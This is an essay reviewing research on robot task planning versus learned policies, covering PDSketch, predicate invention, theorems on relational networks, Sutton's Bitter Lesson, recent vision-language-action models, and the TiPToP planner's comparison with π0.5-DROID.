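The programmers supply six basic operations, including grasping an object, placing it, and moving it while it touches another object. The system divides a single demonstration into steps according to what is touching what. For the ladle, this produces the same four steps as the "hook and grasp" macro, without a programmer having to write them. The system then generalizes the steps so that they also apply to a hammer and a box.

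The system still has to learn where to hold the tool and where to push. In simulated "self-play", it keeps the order of the steps fixed and tries random grasps, contact points and movements. It labels each choice by whether the choice was part of a successful plan, then trains classifiers on 100 samples each to predict which choices will work. When the robot plans later, it still generates random choices but tries the most promising first.

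The table gives the average planning time in seconds over ten trials, with a limit of ten minutes.

| Task | Basic operations only | With the order of steps | With learned choices too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object to the table's edge to pick it up | 89 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Hook a distant object | over 600 | 31 | 3.8 |
| Flip up a plate with a heavy object | 523 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Poke an object out of a tunnel | over 600 | 494 | 98 |
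| Balance an object on a small block | 19 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Stop an object from sliding down a slope | over 600 | 149 | 4.1 |

This comparison separates two kinds of structure, which the comparison of Base with Abs does not. Knowing the order of the steps matters for flipping the plate but hardly helps with balancing, where almost all the gain comes from learning where to put the object.

The system could also combine strategies without more training. In the first of two new tasks, the robot had to push a thin caliper to the edge of the table, pick it up and use it to hook a block. In the second, it had to hook an object and then keep it from sliding down a slope. Over ten runs of each task, the full system succeeded 100% of the time on the first and 90% on the second. With only the order of the steps, it succeeded 20% of the time on the first and never on the second. With only the basic operations,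 it never succeeded on either.

A physical robot arm pushed a plate to the edge of the table in eight of ten attempts and hooked a ball or an apple with a banana in seven of ten. In both failures with the plate, the robot pushed it off the table. With the banana, the robot sometimes gripped the tip or planned to push with a part of the banana that existed only in its faulty 3D reconstruction.

The phrase "a single demonstration" understates the handwork. People wrote the six operations, the demonstration scripts and the goals. For each task, they also set up an arrangement of objects in which the trick would work. Although the objects varied a good deal, the training and test scenes in simulation shifted them by at most 5 cm and turned them by at most 15 degrees from that arrangement.

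### Where the predicates come from

The six operations come with hand-written predicates for holding and support. PDSketch also leaves the choice of predicates entirely to the programmer. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022), Tom Silver and others in Kaelbling's group had already tried to automate this choice. Their system chooses predicates according to how quickly and reliably a planner can use them. In a world of blocks, it invented four predicates, roughly "holding", "not holding", "hand empty" and "nothing above".

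Predicates chosen this way did substantially better than those chosen for accurate prediction or for "bisimulation", which means treating states as equivalent when they lead to the same outcomes. This result is awkward for PDSketch, because Mao and colleagues describe its training formula as a bisimulation objective. The result may matter less there, since a programmer has already picked the predicates with planning in mind.

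Silver's system needed a clean list of object properties as input. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, a later paper from Kaelbling's group, start from camera images and use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. Their method, pix2pred, has four steps:

1. The vision-language model receives images from a few demonstrations and proposes facts that might matter, with synonyms and opposites.
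2. A program lifts the facts, which turns them into predicates.
3. The vision-language model judges whether each predicate is true in each image.
4. A search adds one predicate at a time, always the one that most improves a planning score, and stops when the improvement becomes too small. For each set it tries, it learns PDDL-style actions from the demonstrations.

Athalye and colleagues trained the system on images from a person's point of view, with six demonstrations of cleaning a table and ten of using a juicer. They then tested it on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using new objects, rooms and goals. It produced a correct plan in 15 of 15 cleaning tests and 10 of 15 juicing tests. A vision-language model that planned directly, with the same demonstrations in its prompt, managed 11 and 5. (These figures count correct plans, not whether the robot carried them out.)

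The selection step was essential. In most of the test worlds, the vision-language model proposed over 100 predicates, and in simulation the system failed completely when it kept them all. Letting the model choose which predicates to keep worked better, but not as well as the search, partly because the model picked redundant ones such as both "cooked" and "raw".

All five failures in the Spot tests came from the vision-language model misjudging a predicate, not from errors in the learned actions. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now old, so such errors are probably rarer today. People had to supply the robot's skills, a few starting predicates and an unambiguous description of every object. For the juicer, they also had to mark regions on the table, because the model couldn't reliably tell whether a cup was under the right valve.

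### Learning which actions change what

In *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, Li, Silver and colleagues (2025) have their system search for what each action changes instead of having a programmer specify it. For each possible predicate, the system guesses whether each action makes it true (+1), makes it false (−1) or leaves it unchanged (0). With four actions, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible guesses. The system uses a guess such as [+1, +1, 0, 0] to label the demonstrations, then trains a neural network to fit the labels. If the network fits badly, the guess was probably wrong, and the system uses the error to guide its next guess. It then uses a planning score to select among the remaining predicates.

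This solved an average of 77% of unseen tasks in six simulated worlds, where most existing methods solved less than 35%. The system still relies on sparsity, because having mostly 0 entries helps keep the search manageable. But people assume only that the effects are sparse, and the system learns what they are. People still provide the skills, the predicates used in goals, the predicates that never change during a task, and a transition function for the raw state.

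*Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) also does without demonstrations. A robot moves objects around at random, and a neural network learns to predict what will happen. One layer of the network can output only zeros and ones, and these become the symbols for planning. A second network, without that restriction, checks each plan before the robot uses it and takes over the search if no plan passes. The two networks together succeeded as often as searching with the second network alone, with a fraction of the computation. Random exploration avoids the problem Abs had, because the robot doesn't need a good plan to get useful data. It might work less well in a kitchen, where random actions break things and rarely complete a task such as making tea.

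Mao has recently questioned whether sparsity and locality are the right assumptions to start from. In *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?*, Pan, Liu and Mao (2026) argue that symbols chosen on such grounds "may hinder rather than simplify planning". They think a symbol is useful if fixing its value makes the rest of the problem easy to solve. For example, once a person has decided to carry a bag to the office, they can plan the walk without planning the bag's path separately.

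Pan and colleagues' algorithm looks for regions of the problem where an optimizer would get stuck in a poor solution. It splits each such region in two by adding a symbol, and repeats this until each part is easy enough. For neural networks, it can check whether a region is easy enough only on samples. In simulated and real-robot tasks, the new symbols reduced the computation needed for planning without making the solutions worse. If Pan and colleagues are right, a programmer could describe a kitchen accurately, with sparse and local rules, and still choose variables that make planning slow.

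## Theorems and arguments for built-in structure, and the case against

### When a robot can do without a planner

In the Painting Factory, a cloned policy nearly caught up with PDSketch after training on 1,000 demonstrations. If policies can learn tasks that well, a robot might not need a planner. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023), Mao, Lozano-Pérez and their two PDSketch co-authors worked out when policies can do this.

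Their measure of difficulty comes from working backward from the goal. In Blocks World, a standard test problem, a robot hand moves one block at a time between stacks and a table. Suppose C is on A, A is on B, and the goal is clear(B), meaning that nothing is on B. The last action has to be taking A off B, so the search applies this rule:

```
clear(B)  ⇐  on(A, B);
             clear(A);
             hand empty, while keeping clear(A);
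             then unstack(A, B)
```

A is already on B. To clear A, the robot picks up C, which fills its hand. Putting C back on A would empty the hand as quickly as putting it on the table, but it would cover A again. The search therefore has to protect clear(A) while it empties the hand. It doesn't have to protect on(A, B), because no shortest plan for clearing A moves A. *Regression width* is the largest number of conditions the search must protect at once, which is 1 here. A taller stack takes more steps, but the width is still 1.

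Mao and colleagues prove that their search solves a problem of width k in time O(N^(k+1)), where N is the number of atomic facts, such as on(A, B), that could be true. This bound leaves out some polynomial factors for listing the actions and possible orders. The search has to solve each combination of one goal and up to k protected conditions only once, and there are about N × N^k combinations. With ten blocks, N is 121, so width 1 gives roughly 121² = 14,641 combinations. A plain backward search keeps track of whole sets of goals, and there are 2¹²¹ possible sets, more than 10³⁶. The theorem applies only if the robot can achieve the preconditions one at a time, in some order, without making the plan longer than necessary.

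The next step is to turn the search into a policy. A relational neural network, such as a graph neural network or a transformer, can take in any number of objects. Its depth is its number of layers, and its breadth is the largest number of objects it can relate to each other at once. Mao and colleagues show how to build a network whose layers carry out the steps of the search. If each predicate involves at most β objects, a breadth of (k + 1)β is enough, which is 4 for Blocks World. They find three classes of problem, for goals that consist of a single fact:

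| Network needed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Constant breadth and depth | Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) |
| Constant breadth, depth grows with the number of objects | Blocks World, Logistics (deliveries between cities) |
| No constant breadth | Sokoban (pushing boxes around a warehouse) |

They think no network of fixed size is likely to solve Sokoban in general, or general task and motion planning, in which a robot chooses both its actions and its exact movements. Free space is scarce in these problems, so a box in the wrong place can block everything that comes later. This view relies on earlier proofs that both problems are PSPACE-complete, which most researchers take to mean that they have no efficient general algorithm. It doesn't follow from the theorems about width, which only show that networks of certain sizes are big enough.

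Mao and colleagues then trained policies on small problems and tested them on larger ones. In the Assembly3 task, the robot picks three matching parts, and choosing the first requires looking two matches ahead.

| Task | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3, success | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Assembly3, success | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logistics, success | 3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
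| Logistics, success | n/5 + 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blocks World, average plan length | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Blocks World, average plan length | n/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Here n is the number of objects, or the number of cities in Logistics. Both Blocks World policies always succeeded, because a robot can eventually clear any block by dropping other blocks on the table at random. The deeper network found much shorter plans.

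A policy is enough for some problems, even when they involve more objects than it was trained on. For others, the robot needs computation that grows with the size of the problem. A planner provides this, but so does a network that runs the same layer more times, and neither can solve the worst cases of Sokoban efficiently.

The theorems don't require people to write the structure by hand. The proofs assume a world of objects in which each action changes only a few facts, and a robot could have learned those facts and rules from data. The proofs also cover only discrete actions, whereas a robot arm can grasp a cup in infinitely many ways.

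### The case for designing part of the robot

In Sokoban, the player can step into an empty square, or push a single box if the square behind it is empty. A transition model for the game is therefore tiny, but a good policy probably has no fixed size. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez argue that many problems likewise have a transition model that is simpler than the policy it implies. They add that every action gives the robot a training example for the model, because the robot can compare the predicted result with what happened.

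This isn't true of every problem. A thermostat's policy is one line long, but a model of how heat moves through a house is longer. The argument is strongest for robots that must pursue many different goals in the same world.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez place the ways of programming a robot on a spectrum from "design" to "evolution". At the design end, engineers write as much of the program as they can. This has worked for space missions and nuclear reactors, where the sensor signals are fairly simple and the programmers understand the possible situations in detail. At the evolution end, engineers simulate a vast range of worlds and use a general-purpose algorithm to find a policy. If the robot will have to learn in the customer's house, the algorithm must also produce the robot's learning method.

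They compare these on four criteria: engineering work, computation in the factory, performance after delivery, and the speed of the robot's program. They favor a middle position, in which people specify the modules and learning fills in most of the contents. Because planning is slow, they would train fast policies for common situations and have the robot plan only when a situation is unfamiliar.

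Separate modules also let a robot learn something new without forgetting what it knew. Training one large network on a new task changes weights that its old skills depend on. A teacup detector has its own meaning, so engineers can add a whisk detector without changing it. In one experiment from Kaelbling's group, a robot had learned separate models of pushing and pouring. When a bowl was too far away to pour into, the robot pushed it closer with one hand and poured with the other, though it had never trained on the combination.

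This protects the old modules but not necessarily the robot's performance. A planner considers every available action, so a faulty model of a new action could lead to bad plans for tasks the robot used to do well.

In *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2026) describe the approach as giving an agent a vocabulary of concepts, each part program and part neural network. They say the agent can learn these concepts from little data, recombine and extend them, and apply them to new tasks. In their preprint, *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), they acknowledge that many such systems rely on people to define the basic operations and concepts in advance.

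Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez conclude that the very small amount of structural knowledge in PDSketch makes learning substantially more efficient. The BabyAI results support the efficiency claim, but nobody measured the programmer's effort.

They would also use large pre-trained models, mainly as sources of facts and suggestions. A language model can provide information about where people keep tea, or propose steps for making it, and the planner can use its transition model to check, repair or reject the proposal. They say this improves efficiency without endangering correctness, but that is true only as far as the transition model is correct.

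They also claim that people can more easily understand a robot with explicit models, and they list safety guarantees among other criteria that matter. PDSketch tested neither. A programmer can name a predicate "facing", but a neural network computes it, and the name doesn't guarantee that the network has learned what the programmer meant. Asked in Sciascia's interview *The role of rationality in modern robotics* (2026) whether explicit beliefs and goals were the key to safer and more explainable robots, Kaelbling said she didn't know if they were "the key" but that they could certainly help.

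### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against built-in structure is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and then deep learning, which relies even less on human knowledge, took over.

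Sutton also explains why researchers keep making the mistake. Built-in knowledge always helps at first, and a research project is usually too short for the falling cost of computation to matter. Later the knowledge stops helping and can get in the way. On this account, it is unsurprising that PDSketch does well with 1,000 episodes, and methods with less built-in knowledge will still overtake it eventually.

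Sutton says researchers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about things such as space, objects and symmetries, and should build in only the methods that can discover such things. Space and objects were both on Kaelbling's 2020 list of candidates for built-in structure.

Two of Sutton's points are closer to Kaelbling's view. Sutton thinks search is one of two methods that can scale indefinitely, and planners use search, so his argument is against the hand-written model rather than the planning. He also accepts that modern vision systems use convolution, which is Kaelbling's own example of good built-in structure. They differ over how many more such ideas there are. In the 2026 interview, Kaelbling gave a fairly short list: convolution, breaking long tasks into stages, and "maybe even the most basic ideas of physics and kinematics".

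Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez reply that supposedly end-to-end systems, which learn to map sensor data directly to actions, also contain a lot of human design. People choose the inputs and outputs, the rewards, the learning algorithm and the training environments. This is true, but it doesn't answer Sutton, who never proposed doing without design. Telling a robot that only the object it is facing can block its way builds in an assumption about how the world works, which is different from choosing its camera.

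They concede that learned policies substantially outperform more heavily engineered ones at locomotion and dexterous manipulation. Their better reply, from 2025, is that a policy for everything a household robot might meet would need an enormous network and an enormous amount of experience. It was unclear to them how learning methods could produce such a policy without more structure.

### How far robot policies had scaled by late 2026

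Many of the leading end-to-end policies are vision-language-action models. These models take a text instruction and a camera image and output numbers that specify how the gripper should move (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Google researchers made the first one in 2023 by training an existing model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations.

Companies have since used far more data, and it has helped. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports that the company Generalist raised its average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99% with GEN-1, after collecting more than 500,000 hours of data. Xiaomi (2026) trained a policy on 100,000 hours and found that its errors in predicting actions fell steadily as the data and the model grew. (Smaller prediction errors don't always mean more completed tasks.)

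Generalist's next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after watching a person do it once for 3 to 12 seconds, with no retraining. After researchers taught it to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, it also did so with a banana. Given a dustpan, it used its other hand to push the blocks on and then tipped them into the bowl. This counts against Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's complaint that very few such systems can acquire new abilities after delivery. Generalist claims only that the demonstration brings out something the model can almost do already. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a different kind of transfer. The π0.7 model, from the company Physical Intelligence, folded clothes with two industrial arms, though it had seen folding demonstrations only on much smaller robots.

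Kaelbling proposed a test for such results in the 2026 interview. She said a system isn't really generalizing if each new ability takes a similar amount of additional data. GEN-1.5 seems to pass this test for short tasks that resemble its training. The evidence from commercial use is less clear. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers the company's latest models to customers, who still upload their own data and fine-tune a model for each application. The company says this now takes less data.

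In July 2026, Yao Maoqing of the robot maker AgiBot estimated that robots would need about 100 million hours of data to do common tasks out of the box with 70% to 80% success, according to 董 (Dong) in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. That is up to 200 times as much data as Generalist had for GEN-1.

The result that best fits Sutton's argument comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. Williams reports that it briefly topped RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of specialized models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. It specified the gripper's positions itself, but had to pause for seconds of reasoning between movements, which is too slow for most tasks. In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a test whose tasks include making milk tea, as 新浪科技 (Sina Tech) reported in *具身操控双双封0！*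 (2026).

The 2025 doubt now looks too strong for short tasks. For Kaelbling's test case, making tea in any kitchen, it still looks reasonable.

### A planner against a policy

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez also co-authored the most direct comparison, *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). It presents a modular system that needs no robot training data. Pre-trained vision models estimate the objects' shapes and where to grasp them. A vision-language model turns the instruction into a goal such as On(crackers, tray). A planner then searches for a sequence of actions and exact movements, and the robot carries out the whole plan without looking again.

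They compared it with π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations.

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 22/40 | 27/40 |
| With distracting objects | 27/45 | 12/45 |
| Instructions needing interpretation | 26/40 | 10/40 |
| Several steps | 23/40 | 6/40 |
| Total | 98/165 | 55/165 |

The policy was slightly better at simple tasks and much worse at everything else, which is roughly what Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez would predict. The gap was larger when TiPToP's designers ran the tests. In their tests of eight scenes on their own robot, TiPToP scored 28 out of 40 and the policy scored 9. In tests of 15 scenes by a University of Pennsylvania team, TiPToP scored 42 out of 75 and the policy scored 27.

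π0.5-DROID also wasn't the strongest opponent available. On nine tasks from MolmoSpaces, a large simulated benchmark, it averaged 13.6%, while TiPToP averaged 46.1% and the best other system without training data from the benchmark's simulators averaged 41.3%. A policy that did train on such data reached 60.1%. Neither comparison includes π0.7 or GEN-1.5.

The experiment also shows that a false built-in assumption can cause failures, which the PDSketch experiments didn't test. By default, TiPToP models each object as a convex shape, which fills in the inside of a banana's curve. In simulated trials of putting a banana in a bin, TiPToP failed all ten times and the policy succeeded nine times. A more accurate shape model is available, but it takes about ten seconds per object.

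In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced 31 of the 55 failures to bad grasps, 13 to wrong shapes, 6 to the vision-language model and 5 to the planner. This is some evidence that modular robots are easier to debug. The researchers also taught the system to wipe a whiteboard in less than a day by adding two predicates, one action and one controller.

TiPToP is evidence for planning and for hand-written action models, but not for PDSketch's way of learning them, because people wrote TiPToP's actions in full. Structure can also be built in without a planner. In *Flex-π*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict 3D geometry and features of objects along with its actions. It did up to two to six times as well as the strongest baselines on difficult two-handed tasks. Flex-π builds in space and objects, which Sutton advised against, but a comparison with other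 systems doesn't show how much of the gain came from them.

William Shen says in MIT's *Robots That Think Before They Act* that the team doesn't see planning and learning as competing. TiPToP can't retry when an object slips, but π0.5-DROID can, which suggests a way to combine the two approaches. A planner could call a learned policy to open a drawer, handle the packing itself, and then call the policy again to close the drawer. The planner would need a description of when the policy works and what it changes, which either an engineer or a learning algorithm would have to supply.
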